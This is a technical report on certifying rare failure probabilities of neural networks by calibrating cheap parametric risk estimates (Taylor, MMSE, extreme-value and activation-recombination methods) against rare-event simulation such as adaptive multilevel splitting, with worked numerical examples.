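# Calibrating cheap risk estimates against rare-event simulation to certify large neural networks

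## Why small failure probabilities are costly to certify

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to data, not from rules a programmer wrote. Nobody can tell from the weights how often it will fail. Certifying a network means producing evidence, of a stated strength, that it never fails or fails rarely enough for its intended use.

A network that fails on one input in a million will usually pass a test of a hundred thousand inputs without a mistake. Simulation methods can measure such small probabilities, but they take too much computation to repeat for each of the thousands of cases that a developer may want to check. One possible solution is to compute a rough risk estimate for every case, run the simulation on a few of them, and use those results to correct the other estimates.

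### Risk, worst case and average

An item is one thing whose risk somebody wants to know, such as a test image together with the noise that might fall on it, or a driving scenario with its possible variations. The item's risk, written p, is the true probability that the network fails on it under a stated distribution of inputs. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, build this definition from a network, a distribution D over inputs, and a score s(x) that is zero or above exactly when the network fails on the input x. The risk is then

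p = P(s(X) ≥ 0), where X follows D.

An image classifier gives each class a number and picks the class with the highest. The score s can be the highest number among the wrong classes minus the right class's number, and D can be uniform noise of limited size on every pixel. Changing D changes p, even for the same network and image, so a risk means little unless D is stated. Evaluating the network on one input, called a pass here, shows whether one draw from D fails. This report measures computation in passes.

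Worst-case robustness, by contrast, requires the network to give the right label to every input within a fixed distance of a given image, as *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) defines it. A single failing input violates it, however unlikely that input is. The two measures can give very different results. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 trained image classifiers on both. One was a ResNet-18, a common image network, with ordinary training on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Its accuracy fell to 0.0% under the stronger attacks, which search for a small failing perturbation, so practically every image had a failing input nearby. Yet under uniform random noise of up to about 3% of the pixel range, the images it had classified correctly kept their labels 97.64% of the time.

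The right measure of robustness depends on where the inputs come from. Webb and colleagues accept that against an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest failing input may matter more than how common failing inputs are. The set of failing inputs can even have probability zero. They argue that for inputs that arise by chance, most applications have some acceptable level of risk. In their example, a network that classifies objects in a self-driving car's path will almost certainly fail on some inputs, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe to deploy.

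Average risk, the mean of the risks over all items, does not show how the risk is distributed among them. If 10,000 images have an average risk of one in a million, every image may have that risk, or one image may fail one time in a hundred while the rest never fail. For the ResNet-18 above, the average failure rate under noise was 2.36%, but only about a tenth of the images had a failure rate above 1%.

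### The error of plain random sampling

The obvious way to measure p is to draw n independent inputs from D, run the network on each, and divide the number of failures by n. Each draw counts as 1 with probability p and as 0 otherwise, so it has mean p and variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent draws leaves the mean at p and divides the variance by n. The relative error, meaning the standard deviation of the estimate divided by its mean, is therefore

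√(p(1 − p)/n) / p = √((1 − p)/(np)),

which is close to 1/√(np) when p is small. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, turn this round to get the number of draws for a target relative error δ: n ≈ 1/(pδ²). For a risk of 10⁻⁶ and an error of 10%, that is 10⁸ passes for one item. An error of 1% takes 10¹⁰, a figure that *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) also gives. The reason is easy to see from the product np, which is the expected number of failures. A 10% error requires about a hundred observed failures, and at this risk each of them costs a million passes on average.

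Error has to be measured relative to the true risk because absolute error is uninformative at this scale. An estimate of zero for a risk of 10⁻⁶ has an absolute error of only one millionth, but a relative error of 100%. Zero is also the most likely estimate from a short test, as *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) points out. If the true risk is 10⁻⁶, about nine in ten tests of 100,000 passes show no failures.

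The figure of 10⁸ is, if anything, low. With a standard deviation of 10%, roughly one test in three gives an estimate that is off by more than 10%. Getting within 10% of the true value in 95% of tests takes about 3.8 × 10⁸ passes if the estimate is normally distributed. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) uses Markov's inequality to derive a sufficient number without assuming normality, and its formula gives 2 × 10⁹ here. That bound is conservative, but it shows that guaranteeing a small error can take many more passes than making the typical error small.

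Beck and Zuev note that the accuracy of plain sampling does not depend on the number of input dimensions or the shape of the failing region, so having thousands of pixels in an image does not by itself make the estimate less accurate. Plain sampling requires a lot of computation because failures are rare and each pass through a large network is computationally demanding.

In experiments by Webb and colleagues, 10¹⁰ passes through a tiny collision-detection network with six inputs took about three minutes. Formal verification had shown that 172 of their 500 test properties had failing inputs, but plain sampling with that many passes found no failures for the 8 properties where they were rarest. On an image network with about two million weights, 5 × 10⁶ passes took around an hour. At that speed, estimating a one-in-a-million risk with 10% relative error would take 20 hours for one image and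 about 23 years for 10,000 images. Newer hardware is faster, but each pass takes longer on a network with billions of weights.

### What a test without failures establishes

A tester who only wants to know that a risk is small needs fewer passes. If the risk is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to α and solving for p gives the exact upper limit 1 − α^(1/n) at confidence 1 − α. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives this formula for small medical trials. At 95% confidence, α is 0.05, whose natural logarithm is almost −3, so the limit is close to 3/n. This approximation, called the rule of three, is good for n above 30. For example, a hundred passes without a failure give an exact limit of 2.95%, against 3% from the rule.

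A test with no failures therefore never shows that the risk is zero. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes the same point about drug trials, where "zero events detected" does not mean that a drug is harmless. Bounding a network's risk at 10⁻⁶ takes three million passes without a failure, and measuring a risk of that size to within 10% takes about 33 times as many passes.

The saving depends on the test succeeding, which is reasonably likely only if the true risk is well below the limit. Three million runs produce no failures only 5% of the time if the risk is exactly 10⁻⁶, compared with about 74% of the time if it is 10⁻⁷.

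Bounding the average risk across all the images takes far fewer passes than bounding each image's risk. A tester who spreads n passes evenly over the images and sees no failures can put the average risk below about 3/n, so a limit of 10⁻⁶ takes three million clean passes in total. Giving each of 10,000 images its own limit of 10⁻⁶ takes three million clean passes per image, or 3 × 10¹⁰ altogether. However, the limit on the average doesn't identify which images carry any remaining risk.

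### Statistical certificates and formal proofs

The rule of three gives the simplest kind of statistical certificate, a statement that a risk lies below a limit, with a stated confidence and under stated assumptions. Here the assumptions are that the draws are independent, that they come from D, and that the tested network is the one in use. The confidence describes the test procedure, meaning that if the risk were above the limit, the test would have less than a 5% chance of finding no failures.

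A formal proof gives a stronger guarantee than a statistical certificate because it covers every input in a region and doesn't depend on a distribution or confidence level. If a sound verifier (one whose positive answers are always correct) finds that a network is robust throughout a region, the risk is zero for every distribution confined to that region. A statistical certificate establishes only that failing inputs are improbable under D, so some may still exist.

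Proofs are hard to obtain for large networks because the number of cases can grow exponentially. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive signal and block a negative one. If a unit could do either within the region, an exact verifier may have to consider both cases. In Kwiatkowska and Zhang's toy network with four hidden units, one exact method divides the problem into 16 pieces. With a hundred units that could do either, there are about 10³⁰ combinations. Practical verifiers avoid most of these, but exact methods still take exponential time in the worst case. The problem is NP-hard, so a method whose running time grows only polynomially with network size is unlikely to exist.

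Approximate verifiers replace each unit with simple upper and lower bounds on its output, which lets them handle larger networks than exact methods can. However, the bounds get looser with each layer, so the verifier may be unable to decide whether a safe region is safe. It can also run out of memory. When Webb and colleagues tried one such method on a relatively small network for handwritten digits, this happened at two of the three noise sizes they wanted to test.

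Verifiers have improved since then. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2026, runs on graphics processors and supports transformers, the architecture behind language models. Even so, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, write that neural network verification "remains an open problem". The competition's rules allow at most six hours for a whole benchmark, such as 100 problems at 3.6 minutes each, and a single problem can be one image with one noise size. They also note that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact arithmetic, while real networks run with rounding errors, so a proof may not hold for the network as it runs.

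A faster verifier would not help where the property is false. The ordinarily trained ResNet-18 had a failing input near practically every image, so at that noise size a verifier could prove the property for almost none of them. A developer who wanted to know how probable the failures are would need a risk estimate.

### Combining cheap and costly estimates

Rare-event simulation reduces the computation needed for such an estimate. Importance sampling draws more inputs from the failure region and reweights them to keep the estimate unbiased. Splitting estimates the conditional probability of reaching each of a series of rising thresholds, then multiplies these larger probabilities together. *Safe Start* (2026) reports that, in favourable settings, variance-reduction methods need a sample size that depends only logarithmically on p. Running the simulation for every item in a large test set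 still takes a lot of computation. The scheme examined here uses four steps to try to avoid this repetition.

1. Compute a cheap estimate q for every item, using a formula or a fitted distribution that needs few passes.
2. Choose a few items and run a costly simulation on each. The result is a reference estimate, which the scheme treats as near the truth. The items that have both kinds of estimate form the calibration set.
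3. Learn from the calibration set a function f, the calibration map, that turns a cheap estimate into a predicted risk, and use it to correct the cheap estimates of the remaining items.
4. Issue a statistical certificate for the average risk or for individual items, with an allowance for the errors that remain after the correction.

This report uses an invented example throughout to put numbers on these steps. A developer has 10,000 test images, each with a stated distribution of noise around it. A cheap estimate takes 100 passes, a reference estimate takes 100,000, and the calibration set has 200 images.

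| Work | Images | Passes per image | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap estimates | 10,000 | 100 | 1 × 10⁶ |
| Reference estimates for the calibration set | 200 | 100,000 | 2 × 10⁷ |
| The scheme as a whole | | | 2.1 × 10⁷ |
| Reference estimates for every image | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 × 10⁹ |

If every image had a risk of 10⁻⁶, plain sampling would need 10¹² passes to reach 10% error. Simulating every image would take about 48 times as much compute as the scheme. The calibration set accounts for about 95% of the scheme's compute, so doubling that set to 400 images would reduce the ratio to about 24.

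Both pass counts may be too low. Zhang and colleagues use a hundred passes per image in their benchmark, where they count the failures. A hundred passes without a failure bound an image's risk only at about 3%, so estimating a much smaller risk from them means extrapolating, for instance from how narrowly the network got them right. The 100,000 passes allowed for a reference estimate are few compared with the main experiment by Webb and colleagues, which ran splitting with 10,000 samples and 1,000 random moves per sample, or up to ten million passes at each threshold.

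Researchers have tested the parts of this scheme separately on small transformers and image classifiers, in driving simulators, and in structural engineering. No published study appears to have run all four steps on a large network. In the example, the developer simulates only 200 of the 10,000 images and uses the results to calibrate the risk estimates for the other 9,800. Researchers do not yet know how much accuracy is lost through this 48-fold reduction in computation, or how strong a guarantee the developer can still justify.

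## Cheap parametric estimates and where they go wrong

In the running example, the developer has to extrapolate each image's cheap estimate from 100 passes that will usually contain no failures. Most methods for this are parametric. The developer assumes a shape for some distribution, such as a normal bell curve, fits its few parameters to the data and estimates the risk from its tail.

Several of these methods reduce the problem to one number, b, which is the distance between typical behaviour and failure, counted in standard deviations. The cheap estimate is then

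q = Φ(−b),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below x. For b = 5 the formula gives 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The methods differ in how they obtain b and in what has to be true for the formula to hold.

### Fitting a normal distribution to the margin

The simplest approach is to sample the network's margin and fit a normal distribution to it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) applies this method to language models under the name Gaussian Logit Difference. A language model takes a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a number called a logit to every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit becomes the output. In this paper, an item is a target token, and a "failure" means that the model outputs that token when given a random string from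 a specified distribution.

1. Draw n strings and run the model on each.
2. For each string, record the margin s, which is the target's logit minus the logit of its strongest rival. The model outputs the target when s is above zero.
3. Compute the mean μ and the standard deviation τ of the n margins. For a rare output, μ is well below zero.
4. Set b = −μ/τ and take q = Φ(−b), the probability that a normal variable with this mean and standard deviation is above zero.

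If the margins average −10 with a standard deviation of 2, for example, b is 5. The same steps work for an image classifier.

The estimate requires n passes. For language models, the developer can share these passes between items, because one set of strings gives a margin for every target token. The developer can't do this for images, because each image has its own noise distribution.

The estimate is right only if the margins follow a normal distribution far out in the tail, where the developer has no observations. They can't follow one exactly, because even if every logit were normal, the highest of some 48,000 other logits would not be. Wu and Hilton include the method as a simple baseline. In their benchmark, even with fitted corrections, it did little better than guessing the same value for every token.

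### Linearising the network

A developer can also calculate how noise should affect the margin, without sampling it. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, do so for image classifiers with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ on every pixel. Let g(x) be the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of one rival, so that the rival wins when g falls below zero. The gradient ∇g(x) lists how fast g changes with each pixel, and the developer obtains it by running the network once forwards and once backwards. If the network were exactly linear, noise ε would change the margin by ∇g(x)·ε. That change is a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖∇g(x)‖, where ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector. The number of standard deviations to failure is therefore

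b = g(x) / (σ‖∇g(x)‖).

With a margin of 2, a gradient of length 4 and noise of 0.1, b is again 5. This is the Taylor estimator, named after the Taylor expansion, which approximates a curved function with a straight one near a point.

With more than two classes, each rival i has its own bᵢ. Adding up the separate risks would count some noise twice, because the same noise can lift two rivals above the right class. For a linear network with C classes the exact risk is

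q = 1 − Φ_R(b₁, …, b_C−1),

where Φ_R is the probability that C − 1 standard normal variables with correlation matrix R all stay below their limits. The entries of R are the cosines of the angles between the rivals' gradients. Two rivals with the same gradient direction have a correlation of 1 and add no risk to each other if their limits are equal, while perpendicular gradients give independent failures.

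Φ_R has no closed form, so software approximates it by sampling. The samples have only C − 1 dimensions and need no passes through the network. Han and colleagues propose a shortcut, 1/(1 + Σ exp(−bᵢ)), and find that it stays close to Φ_R, but it is close only in absolute terms. With a single rival at b = 5, the shortcut gives a risk of 0.0067, about 23,000 times the risk given by the normal distribution. That difference would be hard to see on a graph of robustness values near 1.

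The Taylor estimator describes the network well only near the original image. Han and colleagues' second estimator, MMSE (minimum mean squared error), uses the straight-line approximation that fits best on average over the noise. The developer makes N noisy copies of the image, averages the margins and the gradients over them, and puts the two averages into the formula for b. Han and colleagues found that about five copies were enough.

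They also derive limits on the error for decision boundaries with a constant amount of bending, which a matrix A describes. Its eigenvalues λ measure the bending in different directions. For two classes, with σ now standing for the overall length of the noise, u for the gradient and k for a constant, the limits are

Taylor: |error| ≤ kσ λ_max/‖u‖

MMSE: |error| ≤ kσ (λ_max − λ_mean)/‖u‖.

The Taylor error disappears if the boundary is flat, and the MMSE error disappears if the boundary is flat or bends equally in every direction. For more than two classes, the paper multiplies the ratios for all the rival classes together. The resulting limit can't hold in general, because one flat boundary would make the product zero even if the others bend. The limits also apply to absolute error, so they are little use for a risk as small as 10⁻⁶.

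Han and colleagues compared both estimators with plain sampling on several image networks, including a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. MMSE came closest to the sampled values, with Taylor close behind. Both became less accurate as the noise grew, but they stayed accurate up to higher noise levels for networks whose training had penalised large gradients. However, the sampled values came from 10,000 draws per image. A risk well below 10⁻⁴ would usually produce no failures in that many draws, so these results don't show whether the estimators work for rare failures.

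Taylor and MMSE are both fast enough for the running example. On a graphics processor that handled one input at a time, sampling took almost 20 minutes for 50 images, while Taylor took 2 seconds and MMSE took 6, equivalent to roughly 17 and 50 passes per image. When the processor handled many inputs together, sampling took 35 seconds, Taylor less than one and MMSE two, which reduced the speedups to the paper's reported 35-fold and 17-fold.

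Using the network's confidence as the estimate takes even less computation, because the standard softmax function computes it from the logits of a single pass. Han and colleagues found that confidence was only mildly related to measured robustness, even in their more robust networks. This is unsurprising, because the softmax calculation includes neither the size of the noise nor the gradient.

### Distance to the nearest failure point

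Structural engineers have long used a related calculation, the first-order reliability method. Robjanghvad and Youwai (2026) apply it to the collapse of soil slopes in *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator*. The engineer first expresses all the random inputs as independent standard normal variables z. For normal pixel noise, this only requires dividing the noise by σ. The engineer then finds the failing point closest to the origin, called the design point. Since the normal density falls with distance from the origin, this is also the most probable failing point. If its distance from the origin is b, the estimated risk is Φ(−b).

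The usual search starts at z = 0, the undisturbed item, and repeats the update

z_new = [(∇g(z)·z − g(z)) / ‖∇g(z)‖²] ∇g(z).

Each round uses the gradient at the current point to approximate the boundary as flat, then moves to the nearest point on that flat boundary. The first step has length g(0)/‖∇g(0)‖, which equals the Taylor estimator's b for two classes. Later rounds compute the gradient closer to where failures happen, so they can correct the error if the gradient at the original image was misleading.

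Each round needs one forward and one backward pass. Han and colleagues put the computation for such a pair at about three forward passes, so 30 rounds would fit into 100 passes. The search may not converge. It can also stop at a failing point that isn't the nearest one, which makes b too large and the risk estimate too low.

Many adversarial attacks also try to find the nearest failing input, so a developer can use the result to estimate b. A very small failing perturbation doesn't imply a high risk. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and normal noise on all of them has a typical length of about 55σ. If the nearest failing image is 5σ away, typical noise is eleven times as long as that distance. Yet with a flat boundary only about three draws in ten million fail, because almost none of them move the image as far as 5σ in the direction of the boundary.

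Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) worked out this relation between attacks and random noise in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*. For a linear classifier with two classes and noise of equal strength on all d pixels, they bound the length of noise needed to change the label with a given probability. At a probability of 1%, the bounds are about 0.33√d and 1.1√d times the distance to the boundary, or 18 and 61 times for a CIFAR-10 image. These bounds explain why networks can withstand random noise much better than attacks, but they are too far apart for estimating a small risk.

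### How small errors grow in the tail

A small error in b can cause a large error in the estimated risk. The table shows the effect of underestimating b by 5%.

| True b | True risk | Risk with b 5% too low | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 × 10⁻² | 2.9 × 10⁻² | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 1.6 times |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 times |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.5 times |
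| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.1 times |

In the fourth row b moves from 5 to 4.75. The error in the risk grows with b because the normal density falls roughly as exp(−b²/2). A small error δ in b therefore multiplies the risk by about exp(bδ), and for a fixed percentage error in b, δ also grows with b. Overestimating b makes the estimated risk too low by a similar factor. If b is 5 and the estimate is 5.25, the estimated risk is 7.6 × 10⁻⁸, less than a third of the true value.

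Random error in a small sample alone can cause this, even if every assumption holds. When margins are normal, the standard error of b from n passes is about √((1 + b²/2)/n), which is 0.37 for b = 5 and 100 passes. A 95% interval for b then runs from 4.28 to 5.72, and the corresponding risks run from 9 × 10⁻⁶ down to 5 × 10⁻⁹, a factor of more than 1,000. Wu and Hilton used 65,536 passes, which would reduce the random error in the risk to about 15% either way. In the running example, that many passes for each of 10,000 images would take more than 30 times as much computation as simulating the calibration set.

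Linearisation avoids most of this random error because the Taylor estimator doesn't sample the noise. The remaining error is bias, which extra passes don't remove.

### Curvature and additional failure regions

The formula Φ(−b) is exact when a single flat boundary separates the item from failure. The estimate is too low if the boundary bends towards the item, because more of the noise then ends in failure, and too high if it bends away.

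Franceschi and colleagues call a boundary locally approximately flat if, near the item, it lies between two parallel planes at 1 − γ and 1 + γ times the distance to the nearest failure point. They note that the boundaries of image networks look almost straight in two-dimensional slices along random directions. This is reassuring for moderate risks. But with γ = 0.05 and b = 5, a boundary that most people would call flat could lie anywhere between 4.75 and 5.25, and the risk could vary 13-fold, from 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁶.

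Slices can also hide the total effect of bending, since each shows only one direction. Suppose the nearest failure point of a CIFAR-10 image is 5 standard deviations of the noise away (b = 5), and the boundary bends slightly towards the image in each of the other 3,071 directions. If each bend has a radius of about 6,100 standard deviations, or 1,200 times the distance to the boundary, every slice will look straight. But noise moves the image in all of these directions at once, and together the small bends have the same effect as moving the boundary 0.25 standard deviations closer. The risk is then 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, while the first-order reliability method gives 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

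The MMSE estimator removes this kind of error because the average margin over noisy copies includes the total effect of the bending. It is less accurate if the bending is strong in a few directions, because the effect then varies between noise draws and an average can't capture that variation.

Missing a failure region causes a separate error, which, unlike the error from curvature, always makes the estimate too low. The first-order reliability method counts only the region around one design point. If an item has a second region at the same distance in a different direction, the true risk is about double the estimate, and with ten such regions it is about ten times as high. Han and colleagues' formula includes one boundary for each rival class, which helps if different classes cause the failures, but it still misses a second region in which the same rival wins. A developer can look for more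 regions by restarting the search from different points, but an unsuccessful search doesn't show that there are none.

### Heavy tails and extreme-value fits

Fitting a normal distribution to sampled margins does not require a flat boundary, but it uses ordinary inputs to predict extreme ones. Suppose that 99% of the noise draws give margins with a standard deviation of 1, and the remaining 1% push the network into a region where the standard deviation is 2. Failure lies five units from the mean in both cases. The overall standard deviation is 1.015, so a normal fit gives a risk of 4.2 × 10⁻⁷. The true risk is 6.2 × 10⁻⁵, about 150 times higher, and almost all of it comes from the unusual 1%. A sample of 100 passes would contain about one such draw, too few to reveal the problem.

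One response is to fit only the most extreme observations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries this on unwanted answers from language models. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. A query's elicitation probability, written e here, is the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. The developer wants to forecast the highest e across many more queries than the evaluation contains.

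1. Measure e for each of m evaluation queries and convert it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln e), which spreads out the small values.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and note for each the share of queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share, ln P(score > ψ) = c₀ − c₁ψ.
4. Extend the line beyond the data. The score that one query in n will exceed is (c₀ + ln n)/c₁.

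The straight line comes from extreme-value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. In the Gumbel pattern, the line is straight far enough into the tail. The forecast therefore depends on the scores following that pattern, and on the ten highest of a few hundred scores being far enough into the tail for the line to be straight.

For comparison, Jones and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to all m scores, which is the same as assuming that −ln e is log-normal. This method closely resembles the Gaussian Logit Difference but uses a different score in place of the margin.

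They tested the extreme-value and log-normal methods on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each substance. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 evaluation queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To limit computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass per query. The average error on a base-10 logarithmic scale was 1.7 for the extreme-value forecasts, a factor of about 50, and 2.4 for the log-normal forecasts, a factor of about 250. The extreme-value forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the log-normal forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

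The difference was much greater for the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a fixed threshold. This share is a risk p like those discussed so far, where the input is a random query and the failure is exceeding the threshold. The extreme-value forecasts of this share were wrong by a factor of six to seven on average, and the log-normal fit by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. Averaging the forecasts from many random evaluation sets halved the extreme-value error (on the logarithmic scale) but hardly changed the log-normal error. Since averaging reduces random error, most of the log-normal fit's error must have been bias.

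A developer could apply the same fit to the ten highest margins among an image's 100 passes. But Jones and colleagues forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond their evaluation sets, and going from 100 passes to a risk of 10⁻⁶ takes four. They also acknowledge that a line through ten points is sensitive to which inputs happened to be in the sample.

### Recombining activations under an independence assumption

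With Wu and Hilton's Quadratic Logit Decomposition, the developer instead assumes that two parts of the network's internal state vary independently. The method is not strictly parametric, since it uses the recorded values themselves rather than a bell curve or other fixed shape.

A language model's last step before the output is a fixed linear calculation that turns an activation vector, a list of 512 numbers in Wu and Hilton's models, into logits. The developer runs the model on n random strings, records the n vectors and rescales them so that their components have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with one another. The developer then finds the shortest rescaled vector for which the model would output the target token. This vector is the design point again, but among activations instead of inputs, and finding it requires only the linear last step.

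The direction of that shortest vector splits every recorded activation into a part a along the direction and a remainder r. The developer then combines each of the n values of a with each of the n remainders, which gives n² synthetic activations. The estimate q is the share of these for which the model would output the target:

q = (number of pairs i, j for which aᵢ + rⱼ gives the target) / n².

For a given remainder, the values of a that produce the target form a single interval, so the developer can sort the n values of a and look up how many fall inside instead of checking every pair. Most of the computation goes into the n passes. Running 65,536 passes gives 4.3 billion synthetic activations, enough to register probabilities of around 10⁻⁹, while 100 passes give only 10,000, so the smallest estimate above zero is 10⁻⁴. The method therefore suits target tokens, which can share one large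 sample, better than images with 100 passes each.

The gain also depends on how evenly the two parts contribute to the output. Wu and Hilton work through an idealised case with two normal variables. For a probability of 10⁻⁹, their formulas imply that you need about 32,000 passes if both parts contribute equally. If one part counts twice as much as the other, the number rises to 100,000. If only one part matters, it is a billion, the same as for plain sampling.

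Rescaling removes correlation, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Suppose the target appears only when both parts are unusually large, and each is large enough on one string in a thousand. If the parts were independent, the target would appear with probability 10⁻⁶. But suppose the large values all occur on the same 1% of strings, where activations are stronger than usual in both directions. Each part is then large enough on one in ten of those strings. If the parts are independent within that group, both are large enough on one in a hundred of them, so the true probability is 10⁻⁴. The correlation can still be zero, because pairs of large values with opposite signs can offset pairs with the same sign.

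Wu and Hilton found evidence of such a bias in their results. When they gave the method many more samples than its usual budget, its accuracy improved but levelled off below that of importance sampling. They attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption, because the random error from an uneven split between the two parts would have disappeared with enough samples.

### A measured misfit in slope engineering

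Robjanghvad and Youwai compare a parametric fit with a reference estimate for the same system, a simulated slope three metres high whose soil strength varies randomly from place to place. Each simulation gives a factor of safety F, the number the soil's strength must be divided by to bring the slope to the point of collapse, so a slope with F below 1 fails. The parametric fit assumes that F is log-normal, so b is the mean of ln F divided by its standard deviation.

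In weak soil, 113 of 1,000 simulated slopes failed (11.3%), close to the fit's estimate of 12.2%. In somewhat stronger soil, only one slope in 1,000 failed, and the fit gave a failure probability of 2.4 × 10⁻³. Importance sampling with 300 further simulations gave 9.1 × 10⁻⁴ (95% interval 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 12.0 × 10⁻⁴), so the fit was more than two and a half times too high. The fitted b was 2.82, about 10% below the 3.12 from importance sampling. The same percentage error at b = 5 would make the estimated risk twelve times too high.

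A standard goodness-of-fit test might not have revealed the error. It did not reject the log-normal shape for the weak soil or for a third, much stronger soil, and Robjanghvad and Youwai note that the test is insensitive to the tail. The direction of the error was also unpredictable. This log-normal fit overestimated the risk, while the one Jones and colleagues tested on language models usually underestimated it, so a developer can't make such a fit safe by raising every estimate.

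Robjanghvad and Youwai also fitted a linear formula for ln F and applied the first-order reliability method to it. The estimate was 1.6 × 10⁻³ when they fitted the formula to the 1,000 ordinary simulations. Adding the 300 simulations from importance sampling, which supplied data from the failure region, lowered it to 6.7 × 10⁻⁴, just inside the reference interval.

They also tried Bishop's method, a quick hand-calculation formula that engineers have used for decades. Its factors of safety were typically about 3% higher than the detailed simulation's and had a correlation of 0.97 with them, so it ranked the slopes almost correctly. But it underestimated the probability of failure by a factor of 2.6 in the weak soil, where about one slope in nine failed, and by a factor of 8.3 in the stronger soil, where about one in a thousand did. A correction factor learned from the common failures would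 have removed less than a third of the error for the rare ones.

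## Expensive reference estimates from rare-event simulation

To correct low-compute estimates of rare failures, a developer needs accurate measurements of some rare failures for comparison. The running example allows 100,000 passes for each of the 200 calibration images. Plain sampling would usually find no failures in that many passes, so the developer needs splitting or importance sampling.

### Adaptive multilevel splitting

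Splitting breaks one small probability into several larger ones. With thresholds for the score s that rise from L₁ to L_K = 0, the point of failure, the risk is

p = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_K−1),

where the bar means "given that". If each factor is about one in ten, a moderate number of samples is enough to estimate it. In adaptive multilevel splitting, the samples themselves determine the thresholds. Webb and colleagues apply it to neural networks as follows.

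1. Draw N inputs, called particles, from D and compute their scores.
2. Set the threshold at the score that a fraction ρ of the particles reach, such as the top tenth. If that score is above zero, use zero.
3. Record the fraction of particles at or above the threshold and discard the others.
4. Draw N new particles at random from the survivors, so that most survivors appear several times.
5. Move each particle by M random steps, so that the copies spread out.
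6. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold is zero, then multiply the recorded fractions.

The random steps form a Markov chain, meaning each step depends only on the particle's current position. Each step proposes a small change to the input and uses one pass to compute the new score. If the score is below the current threshold, the particle stays where it was. Otherwise the Metropolis–Hastings rule accepts the change with a probability chosen to keep the particles distributed as in the part of D above the threshold. After enough steps, a copy is almost as good as a fresh draw from that part of D.

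As an example, take again normal margins with a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 2, for which the true risk is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. An invented but typical run with 1,000 particles and ρ = 0.1 might go like this:

| Round | Threshold | Particles at or above it | Running estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7.46 | 100 | 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | −5.30 | 100 | 10⁻² |
| 3 | −3.80 | 100 | 10⁻³ |
| 4 | −2.60 | 100 | 10⁻⁴ |
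| 5 | −1.50 | 100 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | −0.56 | 100 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 7 | 0 | 240 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

The estimate is 16% too low. Most of the error comes from the random positions of the thresholds. The true probability of a score above −0.56 is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, but the run puts it at 10⁻⁶.

If the network can't fail, the thresholds rise slowly and never reach zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop the run once the running estimate drops below a chosen minimum, and report a risk of zero. A reported risk of zero means only that the estimate would have been below the minimum.

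### How many particles a run needs

The error is easiest to work out for a version that discards only the lowest-scoring particle in each round and replaces it with a moved copy of another. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, build on this version, called the Last Particle algorithm. Each round multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N. If every moved copy were a perfect fresh draw, the number of rounds K would follow a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p). The estimate (1 − 1/N)^K would then be right on average, with a relative variance of

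p^(−1/N) − 1 ≈ ln(1/p)/N.

For a risk of 10⁻⁶, ln(1/p) is 13.8, so the relative error is about 12% with 1,000 particles and 37% with 100. At a risk of 10⁻¹², the variance only doubles, and the error with 1,000 particles rises to 17%. Plain sampling would need a million times as many passes as it does at 10⁻⁶ to keep the same accuracy.

Discarding nine particles in ten makes each factor less precise. At ρ = 0.1, the relative variance of one factor is 9/N. Over six rounds this adds up to 54/N, which corresponds to a relative error of 23% with 1,000 particles. For equal accuracy, this version needs about four times as many particles and 1.7 times as many passes as the Last Particle algorithm. But it can move all its particles at once, which suits graphics processors, while the Last Particle algorithm moves them one at a time.

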